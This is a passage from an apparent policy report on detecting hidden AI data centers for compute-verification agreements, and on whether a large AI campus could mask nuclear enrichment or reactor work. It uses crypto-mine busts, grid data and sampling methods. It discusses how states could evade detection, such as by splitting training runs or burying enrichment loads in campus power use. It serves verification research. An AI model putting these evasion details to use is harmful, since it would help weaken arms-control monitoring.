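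Building the site would be harder to conceal. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which takes skills similar to those needed to build pressure-resistant capsules. Some 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Analysts can follow these ships by satellite, even when they switch off their tracking signals. Tracking would reveal little if the cable was laid before anyone started watching, or if the work looked like part of an ordinary commercial project.

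Repairs would keep drawing attention to the site. When Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its Llama 3 model, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Operators can fix many of these problems remotely, but some require a person to clean or reconnect a cable. Servers in Microsoft's sealed capsule failed only an eighth as often as those at a comparable site on land, but the capsule contained no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues doubt that sealing would prevent failures in optical links. They think a government could reduce the need for visits by installing enough spare equipment, but that this would cause severe delays.

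They judge underwater sites much less likely than underground sites or ordinary industrial buildings, where technicians can walk up to the machines. Their case against underwater sites is convincing, but the comparison is less well supported because they did not examine the land sites in the same detail.

### Hidden computers that power companies have found

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the best real-world test of whether electricity use can expose hidden computing. Mining machines run day and night, as AI chips do during training, and many owners hide their machines because they are stealing power or lack a license. A utility can look for theft by comparing the energy it sends down a local line with the total on its customers' meters. Wires lose some energy as heat, but a gap much larger than this loss suggests theft.

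Utilities have found quite small loads:

- Near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, the grid company found 150 mining units in a hangar in November 2026. According to Вести.ru's *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*, someone had tampered with the meter, which missed about 5,000 megawatt-hours in roughly half a year. That is an average of 1.1 megawatts. It comes to more than 7 kilowatts a unit, about twice what a typical mining machine uses, so the company's estimate may be high or each unit may hold several machines.
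- In Russia's Kemerovo region, power workers found unmetered consumption and a trailer containing 39 machines at a sawmill, as Потапова (2026), in *В Кузбассе прикрыли незаконную криптоферму*, reported. At 3 kilowatts each, they would use about 120 kilowatts.
- In Mardin, Turkey, a utility found a mine in a shack that looked like a repair shop. TRT Haber's *240 ev kadar elektrik tüketen barakadan kripto madeni çıktı* compares its consumption to that of 240 homes.
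- In the mountains of Puebla, Mexico, a hidden mine stood out because it used far more power than nearby communities, according to RT en Español's *Hallan en México una extraña granja oculta a mitad de la sierra* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid* gives its size as 300 graphics chips.

Such finds can be common when police and the national utility work together, as they do in Malaysia. They seized 75,578 mining rigs in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, an average of about 25 a raid, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026).

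A 150-megawatt site would use more than a hundred times as much power as the Krasnoyarsk mine. A utility that can find a trailer full of computers should easily notice such a site on its own network. Detection would be harder for foreign observers, who usually can't see a utility's records. A government that wanted to hide a data center could also control the utility. And many illegal mines are found because they steal electricity, whereas a government site could pay for its power.

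Officials can estimate how much hidden computing a country has without knowing where it is, as Iran's experience shows. During an internet outage linked to the June 2025 war with Israel, national electricity demand fell by 2,400 megawatts. Iran International reported that Tavanir, the state power company, attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline. Those figures imply about 2.7 kilowatts per machine, which is realistic. But the war also disrupted offices and businesses, so miners may not account for the whole drop.

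Other Iranian officials have given different totals. One estimated 427,000 active machines using more than 1,400 megawatts, according to WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*. Tavanir's chief executive said illegal mining might use up to 3,000 megawatts, as IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* reports. National totals this uncertain would not reveal a single AI site using 150 megawatts, which is only 0.2 percent of Iran's peak demand of more than 70,000 megawatts.

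Most of Iran's illegal cryptocurrency mines are tiny. The 104 that officials found in Tehran Province used about 3,359 kilowatts, an average of 32 kilowatts each. IntelliNews reported that Iran had seized about 240,000 machines, while a Tavanir official quoted by Iran International thought that 700,000 were still running. The two figures may be from different dates, but they suggest that searches had found only a minority of the machines.

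Even with full access to its own grid, Iran's government has also relied on people to find illegal cryptocurrency mines. Residents near one mine complained about voltage drops it caused, according to Iran International. Fortune (2021) reported that the government used spies to look for miners, who hid their machines in places from homes to mosques. By 2026, Iran was offering rewards for tips, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026).

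### Whether verification should depend on power and heat

Proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements have come to rely less on heat and electricity. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) called infrared imaging "particularly promising" because computers give off heat that is difficult to mask. They also suggested measuring activity on the grid or obtaining grid data through espionage, then estimating a site's computing capacity from its energy use. They acknowledged that building a site underground or at a power plant could weaken these signs.

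Any estimate of computing capacity from energy use would be rough even with good data, because chips differ so much in efficiency. A site drawing 150 megawatts would have about 133,000 H100-equivalents if it matched the efficiency of the Abilene site, but only about 51,000 if it matched that of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

Scher and Thiergart also list infrared images and grid analysis among the tools. They suggest that a working data center might stand out because its temperature changes little between day and night. But they think finding secret data centers is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of a verification system. They would rather track advanced chips, since fewer than 20 factories make them. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centers, install cameras to make sure none left, and keep a register of owners and locations.

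Baker, Kulp and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They list satellite and infrared imaging among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade to be used alone. The patchy record of thermal imaging at Yongbyon supports their caution.

Baker and colleagues put more weight on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Training a leading model has taken a large workforce. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These counts leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centers. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance that nobody revealed it that year would be about 5 percent. With 50 people, it would be about 60 percent. A government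 could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the odds of a leak may be lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed.

The nuclear cases support this emphasis, since tips and spying did much to expose Natanz and al-Kibar. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

Koopmanschap and Barten are the most doubtful that hidden sites can be found. They think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that they studied deliberate concealment only briefly, so this range is a judgment rather than a measured limit.

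Chip records do not rule out a large hidden data center. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips they counted to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the chips at the largest hidden site, but the bound is very loose. A million H100s in one place would need 1,300 to 1,500 megawatts, more than the Abilene data center can draw, and would be very hard to miss. The missing chips are more likely to be spread among many owners.

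These researchers agree more than their different emphases suggest. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centers could work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. They worry most that a government could split a training run among smaller sites, such as 20 with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and satellite searches have worked reliably only for larger sites. They guess that splitting the work might add 30 percent to its cost, which a determined government could afford.

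Cankaya (2024), in *Are you secretly training AI?*, was more optimistic about physical signs, arguing that an operator might mask any one of them but that power, cooling and hardware together would make large training sites detectable. This is plausible for a single large site, where hiding one sign often creates another. A private power station, for example, hides the site's demand from the grid but is itself visible. Combining signs helps less in finding 20 small sites, each of which could pass for an ordinary business.

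If computing per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, the work of 100,000 H100s will need only about 12 megawatts in five years. But a hidden site could benefit only if it kept getting new chips. Scher and Thiergart, like Koopmanschap and Barten, propose that inspectors track every new chip from the factory. If they could, an undeclared site would have only older hardware, and its power use and heat would stay as high as when the agreement began.

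## Whether an AI data center could mask nuclear work

There is no documented case of an AI data center hiding nuclear work, and no published study appears to have examined whether one could. The argument that one could is based on scale, since a large AI campus uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat that a secret enrichment plant or reactor on the same site might barely change either.

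AI data centers and nuclear facilities can also share a site openly. In 2025 the US government chose Paducah, Kentucky, as one of four places to develop AI data centers with private companies. The last large plant to enrich uranium by diffusion closed there in 2013, and a startup has announced plans to revive it.

### How much a nuclear plant would add

Campuses of about 1,000 megawatts already exist. The largest that Epoch AI lists, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power. The table compares the nuclear plants described earlier with a campus of 1,000 megawatts total capacity.

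| Plant | Electricity or heat it adds | Share of the campus's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges for one bomb a year, recent machines | 0.02–0.03 MW | 0.002–0.003% |
| Centrifuges for one bomb a year, older figure | 0.14 MW | 0.014% |
| Calutrons for one bomb a year, by rule of thumb | 14 MW | 1.4% |
| Plutonium reactor the size of al-Kibar | 25 MW of heat | 2.5% |
| Diffusion plant the size of Lanzhou | 86 MW | 8.6% |
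| Calutrons at Tarmiya's substation capacity | 175 MW | 17.5% |

Campuses use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. At 60 percent, each share in the table would be two-thirds larger if it were calculated from the power in use instead of capacity.

Even a plant with crude centrifuges would use little power compared with the campus. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the older designs in published documents were at least 25 times less efficient than modern ones. At 25 times the recent figure, a plant for one bomb a year would draw 0.5 to 0.75 megawatts, less than 0.1 percent of the campus's power.

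Outside estimates are too rough to reveal any of these additions. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so a campus estimated at 1,000 megawatts could be anywhere from about 710 to 1,400. Ordinary changes in use are also large. When a 1,000-megawatt campus goes from 60 to 80 percent of capacity, it draws another 200 megawatts, more than Tarmiya's whole substation could supply.

Masking would be harder than this comparison suggests, because the comparison assumes that observers have only a rough estimate of the campus's total power use. A utility's billing meter is typically accurate to within half a percent, which is 5 megawatts here, so a calutron plant of Tarmiya's size would add far more than the meter's error. Observers would have more trouble estimating how much power the campus would have used without the plant. They would need a count of the chips and a good idea of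 what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues list predicting a cluster's power use from its workload as an unsolved research problem.

### The energy-balance test

Over a day or more, the heat leaving a data center should match the electricity entering it. Inspectors could look for a difference:

surplus heat = heat leaving the site − energy entering as electricity or generator fuel

Comparing a site's heat output with its electricity use would not distinguish an enrichment plant from a data center, because both turn electricity into heat. It could reveal a reactor, whose heat comes from splitting atoms. In principle, 25 megawatts of heat beyond what the site's electricity use would produce would be strong evidence of a reactor.

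Nobody could measure the surplus from outside with the methods described so far. On a 1,000-megawatt campus, an error of 20 percent, like those in the plume estimates at Plant Vogtle, would be 200 megawatts, or eight times the reactor's output.

Inspectors inside the campus would do better, but ordinary instruments might still not be enough. Suppose that water carries all the heat away and warms by 10 °C. Two thermometers, each accurate to 0.1 °C, would give an error of about 14 megawatts. A flow meter accurate to 1 percent would add 10, and an electricity meter accurate to half a percent would add 5. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

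√(14² + 10² + 5²) ≈ 18 MW

A surplus of 25 megawatts is only 1.4 times this error, which might justify another look but would not prove much. Repeating the measurement would not help if the error came from a badly calibrated instrument. With thermometers matched to 0.02 °C, a flow meter accurate to half a percent and an electricity meter accurate to 0.2 percent, the combined error would fall to about 6 megawatts, so the reactor should be detectable.

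Those figures describe a favorable case. Real campuses lose heat through many cooling units, some of it by evaporation, and the test covers only the outlets that inspectors know about. The test would work best while the computers were off for maintenance, because a site that still gave off 25 megawatts of heat while using almost no electricity would be very hard to explain.

### How steady a training load is

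An AI data center's power use can look like a steady industrial load when averaged over a day, but during a large training run it fluctuates from second to second. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, and their power use drops during the pause.

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on racks of Nvidia H100 chips. They found that power could fall from near the chips' rated maximum to near their idle level, and that this cycle could repeat as often as about once a second or as rarely as once every few tens of seconds. Most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. At full scale, they wrote, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

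Two later papers calculate similar swings in power. In *EasyRider* (2026), Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues at Stanford estimated that a job using 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. That is a swing of 28 megawatts, or 56 for 100,000 chips. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that each H100 drops from 700 watts to about 100. After allowing for losses in the power supplies, the swing at the grid is 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 megawatts if 100,000 chips change at the same time.

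Smaller-scale measurements support the assumption that the machines' power use rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports tests in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on different numbers of servers. The variation in power rose in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers had fluctuated independently, quadrupling their number would only have about doubled the variation.

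The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has warned that a large data center's demand may fall by 300 megawatts in moments between training phases, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that running finished models to answer users' requests does not create similar patterns.

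These fast swings would not hide a steady load well. If power swung by 300 megawatts every 22 seconds, the average over an hour would be off by less than half a megawatt, and the average over a day by about 0.02 megawatts. Slower changes are the main difficulty. Operators start and stop jobs, repair machines and add chips, and cooling takes more power in summer. An observer cannot average out these changes without knowing when they happened.

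Operators are also learning to remove the power swings, which can damage generators. Choukse and colleagues describe a setting on newer Nvidia chips that keeps power use above a set floor during the pauses. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of the chips' rated power, the setting raised the training job's energy use by 10.5 percent. Inspectors estimating a site's expected power use from its useful computing would have to know about such settings.

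### What meters on the site could separate

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta meters power at a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in five buildings. Power passes through main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each, then smaller switchboards, then panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts, before reaching the racks.

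APlant of 1,000 P-2 centrifuges needs 200 kilowatts, which is 0.13 percent of the site's capacity and would be too small to notice in its total power use. But 200 kilowatts is about 7 percent of a main switchboard's capacity and as much as one whole panel can supply, so detailed metering could register even a centrifuge plant's load if it covered the right circuit.

It would be hard to tell from a site's power draw what the load was. Centrifuges draw steady power, unlike training chips, but a data center has many other steady loads. The switches that connect Meta's chips to one another account for 8 to 9 percent of the site's power budget, or at least 12 megawatts. Cooling power also varies. Planners allowed 300 kilowatts for it on each main switchboard, and summer peaks sometimes exceeded that.

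Ardestani and colleagues found that the owner's rack meters consistently read too high, and they corrected the readings using sensors on the panels. Inspectors looking for missing power by comparing the racks with the panel that feeds them would first need to make the same correction.

Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to check whether declared computing accounts for everything a data center does. They want to detect the undeclared use of thousands of chips over several months, and a thousand H100s draw about a megawatt. A system that sensitive should detect a calutron plant, even if the plant draws only 14 megawatts, the lower estimate. It would probably miss centrifuges unless inspectors traced an unusual reading to the room that held them and looked inside.

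### Which methods would gain the most

A 1,000-megawatt data center campus would do very little to mask a centrifuge plant's power use, because a plant that draws only as much as a supermarket is already inconspicuous. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1993 that the enrichment plants easiest to hide would use energy-efficient methods that need only a few stages.

A data center would do more to hide enrichment methods that use a lot of electricity. Tarmiya's 175-megawatt substation would be large for most industrial districts but small beside a gigawatt campus. The Office called commercial-scale diffusion plants "virtually impossible to hide", partly because they use so much energy. Their electricity use would stand out less now, at least for a plant the size of Lanzhou, but Portsmouth's 2,260 megawatts would still be more than twice the capacity of the campus.

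But these plants had identifying features besides their power use. Tarmiya's magnets and chemical buildings would be easy to tell apart from a room full of servers. A reactor's heat might go unnoticed in the total from a data center campus, but someone would still have to supply the reactor's fuel and extract the plutonium in a separate plant.

Masking is also poorly suited to the countries most likely to need it. Iraq could buy most calutron parts openly, but a country under similar suspicion today would probably have trouble buying hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, which are subject to export controls. Without the chips, it would have a data center's power supply but few computers to show inspectors.

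The spread of AI data centers may do more to mask nuclear work than any site that houses both. As data centers become more common, a large substation with heavy cooling becomes weaker evidence of anything else, and analysts who find such a site will increasingly suspect a data center first. They can test that explanation by checking chip purchases, network connections and the operator's customers, much as inspectors tested Iraq's claim that Tarmiya made transformers.

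### The attention a large campus attracts

A secret nuclear facility would share the campus with thousands of people. OpenAI's Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which argues that vetting everyone on such a project is difficult because they come from many organizations. Any of them could reveal the facility, although most construction workers would never see the hidden part of the site.

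*Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E* (Eubanks, 2025), submitted to Missouri's utility regulator, reports that the power company Evergy now requires high-speed monitoring devices at large customers' sites to measure electrical disturbances that could affect its network. These devices record changes in a site's demand, but centrifuges drawing a steady 0.14 megawatts would cause no disturbance worth investigating.

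Grid operators notice the largest changes from far away. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to grid oscillations of about one cycle per second. In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious level of alert after events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load left the grid within seconds (Cuthrell, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, 2026). That July, a transmission line fault led data centers in Northern Virginia to switch about 3,000 megawatts to backup power (Henry, *Large Load Risk*).

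Researchers also follow big campuses in satellite images. All this attention raises the risk that hidden nuclear work would be exposed, but most of it concerns computing capacity and grid stability. A utility engineer who sees an unusual load has no more reason to suspect uranium enrichment than the Yugoslav builders of Tarmiya had.

### Environmental sampling and other evidence

Even if a data center masked a nuclear facility's electricity use and heat, it would not hide uranium dust. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths or collect soil, water, plants and air, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles too small to see. A particle with a much higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium came from enriched material. The method can work even after a facility is gone. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at al-Kibar after Syria had cleared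 the wreckage.

A particle of enriched uranium does not show where the enrichment took place, because dust travels on equipment and clothing. A plant that has never handled uranium has no such particles. Centrifuge plants also release very little uranium, even when running. Habib explained that the gas in their pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in instead of letting uranium out.

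That makes it hard to search a whole country by sampling its air. A country the size of Iran would need more than 16,000 stations placed 10 kilometers apart, and halving the spacing would quadruple that number. Habib noted that most proposals therefore cover only selected areas, which can leave gaps.

If nuclear work were hidden at a large data center, inspectors could sample one known campus instead of searching a whole country. OpenAI's Abilene site, for example, covers about 3.5 square kilometers. Inspectors would still need a reason to suspect a particular campus and permission to enter it. The IAEA routinely visits declared nuclear sites, which do not include data centers. But countries that have accepted its Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access, must let it take samples at other places it specifies or help it resolve its questions in another way.

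Radiation mainly helps reveal plutonium production. A reactor's shielding absorbs most of the radiation from its core, so a detector outside the fence might register little. But when a plant dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, the fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that air samplers can sometimes detect downwind.

Deliveries are a less reliable sign, because a single truck could carry the natural uranium for one bomb and a large campus receives many trucks. Checks on the uranium itself may work better. A plant that started with reactor-grade uranium could be quite small, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that international safeguards are designed to detect anyone diverting that material from civilian use. Inspectors can detect diversion only of uranium they know about. Syria, for example, did not disclose its stock of uranium metal until 2026.
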